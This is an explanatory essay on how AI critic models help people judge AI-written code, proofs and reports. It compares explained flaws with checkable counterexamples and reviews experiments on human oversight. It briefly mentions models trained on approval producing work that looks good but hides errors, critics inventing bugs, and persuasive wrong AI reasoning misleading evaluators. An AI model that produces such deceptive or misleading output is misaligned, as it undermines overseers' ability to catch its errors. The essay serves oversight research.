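# Explaining a flaw versus demonstrating it: how critiques can help people judge AI work they do not fully understand

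## What are the two ways a critique can show that work is flawed?

A critique points out a flaw in a piece of work to whoever has to accept or reject it. In AI research on critiques, an AI system called the *author model* writes a program, a proof or a report, and a person called the *evaluator* has to judge it. A second AI system, the *critic*, looks for flaws and reports them to the evaluator. Sometimes the evaluator is a weaker AI model instead of a person. The critic can try to help the evaluator understand why the work is wrong, or it can provide something the evaluator can check without understanding the work, such as an input that crashes a program.

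### Judging work one could not have produced

The arrangement matters because people increasingly have to judge AI work that they did not write and may not follow. This is an everyday task in software, where programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague reads before they take effect. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Since AI began writing code, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% had found it easier. About a quarter ran into subtly incorrect code at least half the time, and more of them thought this had become more common than thought it had become rarer. Authors who could not explain or justify their own changes had become more common for 49% of respondents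 and less common for 26%. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have damaged the way people view their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

Mathematics offers a more extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians cannot yet read it in any useful sense, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but they know it is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the statement experts had already vetted, and that several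 independent programs checked the proof itself. An explanation of the proof's ideas is still to come. Most AI work comes without a machine-checked proof, so for a pull request or a research report the practical question is whether anyone can find something wrong with it.

Researchers proposed using AI to help with this well before models could work on such a scale. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observed that people struggle to judge work that is very technical, very complex or slow to show its effects. It suggested recursive reward modeling, in which people train an AI system on tasks they can judge, then use it to help them judge the work of a more capable system, and so on. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried a simple form of that help by training models to write critiques in ordinary language, and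 *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the idea to code. Researchers did this work because they worried that a model trained on human approval might learn to produce output that, as OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) put it, would "look good to humans" while containing errors that people systematically miss.

All of this assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. As Saunders and colleagues write, "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." This is plainly true of many flaws. A reviewer who has missed a misspelt variable name will see it as soon as someone points to the line. But some flaws are *deep flaws*, which the evaluator could not find alone and cannot readily understand even when told about them. Whether a flaw is deep depends on who is judging and how long they have. A specialist with a free week may follow an argument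 that a competent reviewer with twenty minutes cannot. For deep flaws, the assumption holds only if the critic can go beyond describing the flaw and supply something the evaluator is able to confirm.

### One wrong program, two critiques

Suppose someone asks for a program that takes a list of numbers and returns the largest product of any two of them. That request is the *specification*, which states what the work is supposed to do. The author model writes a program that sorts the list and multiplies the two largest numbers. Given 3, 5 and 8, it correctly returns 40, and it gives the right answer for every list without negative numbers.

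An *explanatory critique* succeeds only if the evaluator comes to understand why the work is wrong. Here the critic might write that two negative numbers can have a large positive product, and that the program never considers it. To have good reason to reject the program on that basis, the evaluator has to know that a negative times a negative is positive, read the code closely enough to see that it uses only the two largest numbers, and check that the specification allows negative numbers. They then have to conclude from these facts that the program must fail on some list. These steps are easy in this case, but a mistake in any of them leaves the evaluator either unconvinced by a true critique or convinced for a bad reason.

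*Checkable evidence* is a counterexample, a failing test or some other reproducible demonstration that the evaluator can confirm without understanding the work. The *witness* is the specific object that proves the flaw once someone checks it. For this program, the list -10, -9, 1, 2 is a witness. The evaluator confirms that the specification allows the list, runs the program and gets 2, then multiplies -10 by -9 and gets 90. This shows that the program is wrong, and the evaluator doesn't have to read its source code. They also don't need to know that 90 is the largest product, only that it is larger than 2.

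An evaluator can learn far more from the explanation than from the list. Someone who has followed the explanation can work out that the program fails exactly when the product of the two smallest numbers exceeds the product of the two largest, and that the repair is to compute both products and return the larger one. An evaluator who has only the list cannot tell whether the program fails on one list in a billion or on half of them, or distinguish a real repair from a patch that returns 90 for this one list and changes nothing else.

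The list's advantage is that the evaluator does not have to trust the critic. A critic could report, just as fluently, that the program goes wrong on positive numbers whenever the largest appears twice. This is false, since the program correctly returns 25 on 5, 5, 1. But programs of this sort do sometimes have that bug, and an evaluator who cannot read the code has no good way to dismiss the report. If the evaluator asks for a list instead, the critic cannot supply one, because no list of positive numbers makes this program fail. Whether people see through false explanations in practice is a question for experiments, but they do not need to when they can ask for a list.

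Most readers will have followed both critiques, so this flaw is not deep. If ten thousand lines of heavily optimized code made the same mistake, an expert might need a day to work through the explanation, but the witness could still be four numbers.

The critic still had to find those numbers. *Conversion* means turning a flaw that a critic can explain into checkable evidence of that flaw, and it takes some work even here. The list -1, -1, 1, 2 contains two negative numbers, but the program correctly returns 2 for it. To get a witness, the critic has to choose negative numbers far enough from zero that their product is greater than that of the two largest numbers. The critic now needs the understanding that the evaluator needed to follow the explanatory critique, although a critic could also have found the list by trying many at random.

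### The general form

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, state the logic in a way that covers programs and much else. A claim consists of some conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true when every x that meets the conditions also has the property:

for every x, H(x) ⇒ P(x).

A counterexample is a particular x\* for which H(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false. One is enough to refute the claim, since the claim was about every x. In the example, x is a list, H(x) is the condition that x contains at least two numbers, and P(x) is the condition that the program, given x, returns the largest product of two of them.

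Both halves need checking. Suppose a critic offers a list containing only the number 7, and the program crashes. Anyone can reproduce the crash, but it doesn't show that the program violates its specification. A single number has no pairs, so the specification doesn't cover that list and H is false for it.

Sinha and colleagues built a benchmark on this form, using flawed programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The AI model under test has to produce an input x\* that breaks the program. A script first checks that the input obeys the constraints in the problem statement, which settles H. The computer then runs both the flawed program A and a correct solution A\* on it. If A(x\*) ≠ A\*(x\*), the counterexample is valid, and no person has to understand either program. Outside contests, an evaluator faced with new AI work rarely has a correct solution and must settle P another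 way, such as by multiplying -10 by -9 in the example above.

The same idea works for parts of a larger argument. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a critique as a claim of error together with a witness, which a verifier with a limited budget marks as upheld, rejected or unresolved. For example, a person who may be unable to confirm a whole 50-page proof can still check whether one disputed step follows from the step before. A confirmed witness establishes that the work is wrong, but if no critic finds one, the evaluator learns only that the work survived those critics. Some flaws have no short witness to find.

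### Which part carries the verdict

Real critiques tend to mix the two kinds. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, the author model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. An evaluator can confirm part of this mechanically, because the word "Minecraft" appears in the story, but has to understand what the summary was for to judge whether the omission makes it a bad one. Other critiques in the same work are almost pure evidence. In one task, the author model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, and the critique is a clause that its answer fails to satisfy, which an evaluator can confirm with three look-ups. The witnesses that Marro and colleagues have in mind vary in the same way. An evaluator can check a failing test without understanding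 the program, but to confirm an algebraic error in a proof they have to follow at least the line that contains it.

When a critique combines an explanation with a test, one way to find out which part supports the verdict is to delete the explanation and see whether the evaluator would still be justified in rejecting the work. Suppose a critic writes that two negatives can have a large product and adds "try -10, -9, 1, 2". The evaluator could still reject the program based on that input, though the explanation helps the programmer fix it. Now suppose a critic submits a test that expects the program to report an error when given an empty list. The program returns 0, so the test fails every time, but the specification did not mention empty lists. Whether the program is flawed therefore depends on an argument about what the person who asked for it would have wanted. The failing test adds little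 to that argument, even though it makes the critique look like checkable evidence.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make a similar distinction for conversations in which a language model defends an argument that its user could not have produced. The user may question a premise, propose a counterexample or ask for a test to run. Questions that only seek clarification can guide what the user checks next, but they do not count as evidence. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model answers. Suppose a conference schedule must satisfy J requirements. If the organizer picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, that is one chance in 200. If a critic names the two clashing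 talks, the organizer can use the records to decide whether they conflict, relying on the critic only for where to look.

Working programmers seem less ready to rely on evidence. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have verified a pull request enough to approve it. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves, 23.8% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour, and 8.8% chose an explanation from the person who prompted the AI or in the change's description. For changes written by people, tests came first, at 41.0%. Some respondents complained of superficial AI-generated tests and of explanations that left them less certain.

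These reported habits concern approval. Approving a program means accepting a claim about every input it may receive, which a few passing tests cannot establish, but one input on which it fails is enough to reject it. A reviewer could reasonably decide that passing tests are not enough to approve an AI-written change, yet still reject the change because of a single failing test.

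## Do explanations teach people enough to confirm a flaw?

Counting the flaws that people report does not show whether they understood the critic's explanations. Someone who accepts everything the critic writes will report every flaw it names, real or invented, while someone who understood the explanations will report the real ones and reject the invented ones. To tell the difference, an experiment has to compare how people do when the AI is right with how they do when it is wrong. The first experiments on critiques made that comparison only in part.

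### Pointing at something people could look up

Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a passage of a few pages, a question about it and a short summary meant to answer the question. The labelers had to list as many faults in the summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot.

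Labelers found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques. On the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers working alone. The researchers worried that labelers might be accepting bad critiques, so they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge whether each critique was valid. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when labelers had help and 73% when they did not, so labelers were about as discriminating with the model's help as without it. They also wrote more critiques with help. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

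This is a real gain, but the flaws were not deep. If a critique points out that a summary leaves out an important event, the labeler can find the event in the passage and confirm that the summary omits it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), who built *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of flawed solutions with errors marked by experts, call these tasks relatively simple compared with problems that take deep expertise to evaluate.

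OpenAI's later experiment with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize code, used harder material. The contractors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* had a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult manuals. Some started with the critic's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them. Their critiques were substantially more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than the critic's own. They contributed mainly by deleting comments, so their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the critic's, but still more than those of contractors working alone. Experienced programmers therefore recognized some of the false explanations but left others in.

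It is hard to know how the contractors recognized them. A contractor who doubted a comment could have reasoned about the code or run it on an awkward input, and only reasoning about the code depends on understanding the explanation. The researchers also had trouble getting people to judge critiques. They planted bugs in the code partly because contractors might not be able to tell whether an obscure claim was true, and contractors agreed more about a critique's quality when they had a description of a known bug to compare it with. Most of the programs were short. Real bugs can be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and the researchers did not test any like that.

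Another result shows why the missing comparison matters. The team ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless", and asked people to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Much of the difference presumably comes from real flaws that the first person missed. But nobody knew in advance which answers were flawed, so the 24% could also include cases where a false critique persuaded people.

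### The thesis that only verification helps

Research on AI advice in general suggests a possible reason for these mixed results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Whether the explanation describes how the AI reached its answer hardly matters for this purpose.

Their main example is a maze that an AI system says has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws the path, the person can trace it to check the claim. But a drawn path that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has no solution. How useful the path is also depends on the question. A path to one of three exits does little to show which exit is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to all three would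 be enough, though a person would still have to trust that no shorter path exists.

The same kind of explanation can therefore be useful in one task and useless in another. Suppose an AI system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. Reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. Now suppose the system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The system may have relied on that praise, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlights will wrongly conclude that the classification is correct.

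Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The pair did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. The tasks in those cases were trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions in which people could converse with the AI. None of the other 24 results clearly showed this benefit. In three of them, the pair did better than either alone, but this also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

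The contrast between five out of five and none out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations enabled verification, and they already had the results. Some of their decisions could have gone the other way. For example, they counted written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long documents as unverifiable in one study, but as verifiable in another where people could ask the model follow-up questions. Many of the 24 negative results also come from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where the outcome depends partly on chance and no explanation could settle it. The contrast may therefore have as much to do with the tasks as with the explanations. Fok and Weld partly accept this, since they argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

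Comparing the joint score of a person and an AI system with their separate scores is also a flawed test, because the joint score can be higher than both without anyone verifying anything. Suppose someone knows the answers to 50 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 62. The AI gets 75% right on both halves. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the rest, they will score about 87.

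This may have happened in one of the five successes, a 2022 experiment in which people chatted with a language model before answering. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed its transcripts. On exam-style knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than people who answered wrongly (4.5 versus 5.6), and those who sent none did best. This would be expected if people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The reanalysis found no such pattern for questions about long stories that people had no time to read, and Fok and Weld probably counted this half of the experiment. They may well be right to call it a success, but better joint performance does not prove that anybody checked the AI's reasoning.

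The thesis also covers only single decisions, and Fok and Weld explicitly leave open whether explanations might teach people something they can use later. Most of the AI systems in their table were far weaker than current ones, but newer experiments can test the first part of the thesis on better models.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct test. It asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output. They focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest. On these, unaided people were right 69.3% of the time and the assistant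 about 60%.

Only one of the nine kinds of help, showing people the search results and quotations alone, produced a significant improvement, to 73.3%. With this help, people improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the assistant had judged correctly, and did no worse on those it had judged wrongly. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, the highest figure in the experiment. But they did significantly worse than people with no help on the sentences it had judged wrongly, and the two effects cancelled out.

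This is close to what Fok and Weld would predict. A reader can compare a quotation with the disputed sentence, but people could not reliably tell when the reasoning, which was the explanatory part, was wrong. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate.

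Two experiments from 2026 used harder and more varied questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) drew on graduate-level science problems, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying, using the questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. People saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions where the model's suggestion was right. Where the suggestion was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

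Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. They took the majority answer of three people for each item. One form of help showed three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the items that the model got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When the model's first choice was wrong but the correct answer was on the list, people picked the correct answer only 11% of the time in one set of deception questions and 16% in a set about values. On unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

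The drop was similar with a second form of help, in which another model split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

| Help that people saw | Change when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when the AI was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
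| Quotations only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | about +15 | significantly lower |
| Two answers with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
| Three answers with rationales (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Question split into parts, mostly pre-filled (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

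Not all of these experiments tested critiques. Xu and Shi and their colleagues mostly showed people answers with reasons, and a critic that attacks someone else's answer might make readers more alert. But the experiments do test whether readers can tell when a plausible argument is wrong, which every explanatory critique depends on. Most of the participants were not specialists.

Specialists also seem to struggle to catch errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Noticing an error often did not change what they did next, since they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Better presentation may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without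 Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display for checking AI agents' work that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Research that made wrong answers look better

Perhaps these people didn't have enough time. Recchia and colleagues gave their participants much more. For the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias*, they recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Participants first estimated which option was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half of them also received research guidance from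 GPT-4, consisting of six questions that might help them check its answer.

The guidance made no significant difference overall. Participants who had it got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4 itself got 75% right, so people would have done slightly better by skipping the research and accepting every answer. They did learn something from the research, because their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose more when the answer was right than when it was wrong. But after 20 minutes of trying to check a wrong answer, people were on average more confident in it than before.

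Judging by the participants' notes, this may be because many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant, given a wrong answer, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if a search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and searches never contradict right answers. If a search would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, finding nothing should raise confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2), or about 94%. If it would do so only 10% of the time, confidence should rise to just 77%. A non-specialist looking into a point of surgery for 20 minutes is probably closer to the second case, but may feel closer to the first. The guidance could have improved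 these odds, but experts thought only 39% of the questions GPT-4 had suggested for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple kinds of help they tried. Nobody told the participants what was wrong with the answer. A good critic would have given them a particular claim to look up, which might have helped a great deal. But looking up claims could also make a false critique more convincing, because an evaluator who reads about an invented flaw will find plenty of material on the subject and may find nothing that contradicts the critic.

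### The right verdict for the wrong reason

So far the measure of success has been whether people reach the right verdict, which is too generous for an explanatory critique. Suppose an evaluator believes the false report, from the earlier example, that the program fails when the largest number appears twice. They will reject the program, which is the right verdict because it fails on some lists with negative numbers. An experiment that scores verdicts would count this as a success. But the programmer would then try to fix a fault that does not exist and leave the real one in place, and the evaluator might later reject a sound program for the same imaginary reason.

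*FindTheFlaws* shows how often a correct verdict comes with bad reasoning. The researchers took one proposed solution to each of 648 programming problems. About half of the solutions were correct. For each solution, GPT-4 wrote one argument that it worked and one that it did not. People with programming expertise then looked for mistakes in the arguments and found them in 323 of the 648 that reached the right verdict.

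The researchers also tested experts on such arguments. The experts correctly judged whether an argument gave the right verdict on a program 92% of the time, but when they had to say what was wrong with a faulty argument, their description matched the reference only 60% of the time. The match rate was 26% for arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. On medical questions chosen because GPT-4 did badly on them, a single clinician gave the right verdict on 58% of the model's answers and identified the same error as the reference in 34% of the flawed ones.

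These figures probably make the experts look worse than they were. A bad argument can contain several errors, so two careful readers may pick different ones, and an AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity. Still, the gap is large. When they read through the failures, they saw that both people and models tended to overlook bad reasoning when it led to a conclusion they knew to be correct, which fits the drop to 26%.

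The experts did much better when judging the programs, getting 98% of their verdicts right. When the dataset was being built, anyone who called a program wrong had to supply a test case that it failed. People were judging different things, so this was not a controlled comparison of tests with explanations. But a failing test removes one source of error, because the evaluator rejects the program for something it actually does.

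### Can an AI system teach an expert something new?

Most of these experiments gave people a few minutes with each explanation and then asked for a decision. They do not show that people cannot learn what the AI has learned, and some evidence suggests that experts can. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

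They looked for patterns in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network that corresponded to a plan extending over several moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and if another AI system that did not yet have the idea could learn it from examples. For each remaining idea, they collected chess positions in which AlphaZero's best move depended on it.

Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, took part in three stages. First they chose moves in four positions for each of three or four ideas. Then they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they chose moves in new positions that depended on the same ideas. The grandmasters received no written explanation and had to work out the ideas from the examples, which is how chess players often learn.

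In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black could drive it away by advancing a pawn, then moved it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's defences, which justifies the apparent waste of time and, in one continuation, allows White to sacrifice the queen. After seeing the continuations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what it achieved. This player had matched AlphaZero in none of the first four positions, but did so in two of four new positions involving the same idea.

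All four grandmasters improved, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. But each test had only 12 positions for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, so the smallest gain was one extra correct move. Together, the four went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24.

The study also had no control group that took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between, so some of the gain could come from practice or from easier positions in the second test. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and they sometimes mentioned that move in their notes and then played another.

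The result is encouraging but has limited bearing on everyday evaluation. The students were grandmasters, among the best players in the world, and the researchers had chosen ideas that were easy to teach. The grandmasters still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves afterwards. A reviewer facing a deep flaw in an unfamiliar program will probably know much less about the program than the grandmasters knew about chess, and nobody will have chosen the flaw because it is easy to teach.

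### What understanding costs

Schut and colleagues do not report how many hours the grandmasters spent, but they kept the number of positions low because each one took considerable time. Each player studied 36 to 48 positions over the three stages, counting repeats. If each position took 15 minutes, which is only a guess, that would be 9 to 12 hours for three or four ideas. Other experts also needed a long time for a single judgment. The CriticGPT contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique, and the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* took a median of 29 minutes per question. The freelancers in the confirmation-bias experiment each did about 16 hours of research but were no more accurate than the model they were checking.

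Confirming a witness can be much quicker. Checking the list of four numbers in the earlier example took one run of the program and one multiplication. Some witnesses take far longer to confirm. None of these experiments timed explanations and witnesses on the same flaws, so there is no measured ratio between the two. The critic also has to work to find the witness, but this takes none of the evaluator's time.

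Teaching might still be worthwhile if one lesson helps with many later flaws. Suppose a lesson takes T minutes, the evaluator then needs r minutes to confirm each flaw of that kind by reading the work, and confirming a witness takes c minutes. Confirming n flaws takes T + nr minutes with teaching and nc minutes with witnesses. Teaching is faster only if r is less than c and n is greater than T / (c − r). If the work is ten thousand lines of code and the witness is four numbers, r is far larger than c, so teaching is slower for any number of flaws.

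This calculation assumes that a critic has already found the flaw and produced a witness for it. A lesson can also help when no critic has done either. For example, a reviewer who has learned that two negative numbers can have a large product may think to test the next program with negative numbers.

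## Which flaws can be shown by something short that anyone can check?

A critic can use a witness to show a flaw and save the evaluator time only if a short witness exists, the critic can find it, and the evaluator can check it.

The first condition can fail no matter how capable everyone is. Suppose someone asks the author model to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The model checks the numbers from 1 to 100 and presents this as a proof. The work is flawed, since a hundred cases do not prove a claim about every number. But the claim is true, because n³ − n is the product of three consecutive numbers, which include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number. No critic can find a counterexample, so the evaluator has to understand what a proof is to reject this one.

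Sometimes a witness exists but nobody can find it. For example, a program might work correctly except when a cryptographic hash of its input equals one particular value. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can work backwards from the string to an input. A critic who reads the code can explain the fault exactly, and an evaluator who had a bad input could confirm it by running the program once. But to find that input, the critic would have to invert the hash. Saunders and colleagues give inverting a hash as an example of a task where recognizing a right answer may be much easier than producing one.

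The third condition fails when the critic has a good witness but the evaluator cannot judge it. A tax program might return 4,310 for a household when the right figure is 3,980. The household's details fit on one page and anyone can run the program, but only someone who knows the tax rules can tell that 4,310 is wrong.

Fok and Weld draw on a similar list from the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information to solve the problem within it. Members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognize a solution, and the member who has one needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

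### One case against a claim about all cases

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one case refutes the claim that the formula always gives a prime, which someone might well have believed after checking the forty values before it.

This asymmetry follows from what it means to deny each kind of claim:

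- "Every x has property P" is false exactly when some x lacks P.
- "Some x has property P" is false exactly when every x lacks P.

A critic can refute a claim about every case with one counterexample, but refuting a claim that something exists requires ruling out every candidate. If the author model's claim is that some timetable meets all of a school's requirements, the critic can't refute it by producing one that doesn't.

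Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, though it can show that failures are rare. If a program passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of them. But a program that fails on one input in a million would pass all 10,000 tests 99% of the time.

Some claims about every case have short proofs because of how the problem is structured. If a printed maze has no route from its entrance to its exit, an unbroken line of wall separates the two. The evaluator can rule out every route at once by tracing that line. For many other problems, nobody knows of a similarly short proof.

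### The comparison with NP

Computer scientists study this difference between finding an answer and checking one. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a proof that is short and quick to check, though it may be hard to find. "Short" and "quick" mean that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. *Co-NP* is the class of questions for which every correct "no" has such a proof. *P* is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP, but *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) noted that the question was still open in November 2026.

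The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. This is the logical-formula task from Saunders and colleagues. In one of their examples, the model set a and f to false and g to true. One clause required g to be false, f to be true, or a to be true. None of these holds, so the assignment is wrong, whatever the other clauses contain.

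It is much harder to expose a model that wrongly claims a formula has a satisfying assignment but does not give one, because the critic has to show that every assignment fails. With three variables there are only eight to try, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Programs that solve these formulas can often rule out huge numbers of assignments at once and write out a proof that they have done so, but nobody knows a method that gives a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula. If one existed, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Saunders and colleagues gave their models only formulas that had a satisfying assignment, so this difficulty never arose.

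The history of 3-SAT also shows that a witness can take decades to find. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. One sufficiently fast algorithm would refute it. Researchers derived many other results from the hypothesis, and it stood until OpenAI announced such an algorithm in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with one that a Claude model had discovered.

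An evaluator could not have confirmed either algorithm by running it on examples, because the claim that it is always right and always fast covers every formula. Both companies supplied proofs that a computer can check. The new algorithms can also show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and a full record of the computation would prove it. But the known bound on their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so they do not guarantee a short proof.

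Saunders and colleagues use these classes to explain why critiques are a natural way to help people supervise AI systems. They treat a person as a computer limited to quick calculations and a model as a computer with unlimited power, then ask which questions the person can reliably train the model to answer. If people train the model by demonstrating the task, they have to solve each problem themselves, which corresponds to P. If they judge the model's answers instead, they only have to check solutions, which corresponds to NP and co-NP.

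A critic takes them one level further, to questions of this form:

is there an answer a such that, for every critique c, the evaluator would find c invalid?

The evaluator can judge critiques of the answer instead of the answer itself. Further levels add critiques of those critiques, and debate between AI systems extends the same idea.

The analogy leaves out two of the difficulties that a real evaluator faces. Its critic has unlimited power and finds every witness that exists, so the second condition always holds. An answer also counts as good whenever no critique of it would convince the evaluator, so a flaw that nobody can demonstrate does not count as a flaw.

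### Sorting flaws by how they convert

The three conditions separate flaws that a critic can usually convert from those it can convert only in part or hardly at all.

| Flaw | What a critic could hand over | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | | |
| False claim about every case | One case where it fails | Finding the case |
| Crash | The input that causes it | Whether the specification allows that input |
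| Misquotation | The passage in the source | Access to the source |
| Plan beaten by a better plan | The better plan | Agreement on what "better" means |
| **Partial** | | |
| Statistical error | A calculation, or a rerun of the analysis | Missing data or missing details of the method |
| Hidden assumption | A simulation or reanalysis in which the result changes | Whether the assumption is false in reality |
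| **Hard** | | |
| Gap in the proof of a true theorem | A case that breaks one step, if the step is false | Nothing contradicts the theorem |
| False claim that a solution exists | Often nothing short | Ruling out every candidate |
| Fault on very rare inputs | One such input | Finding it |
| Poor design whose cost comes years later | A trial run of a likely change | The cost has not happened yet |
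| Conflict of values | Figures showing who gains and who loses | People disagree about whether it is a flaw |

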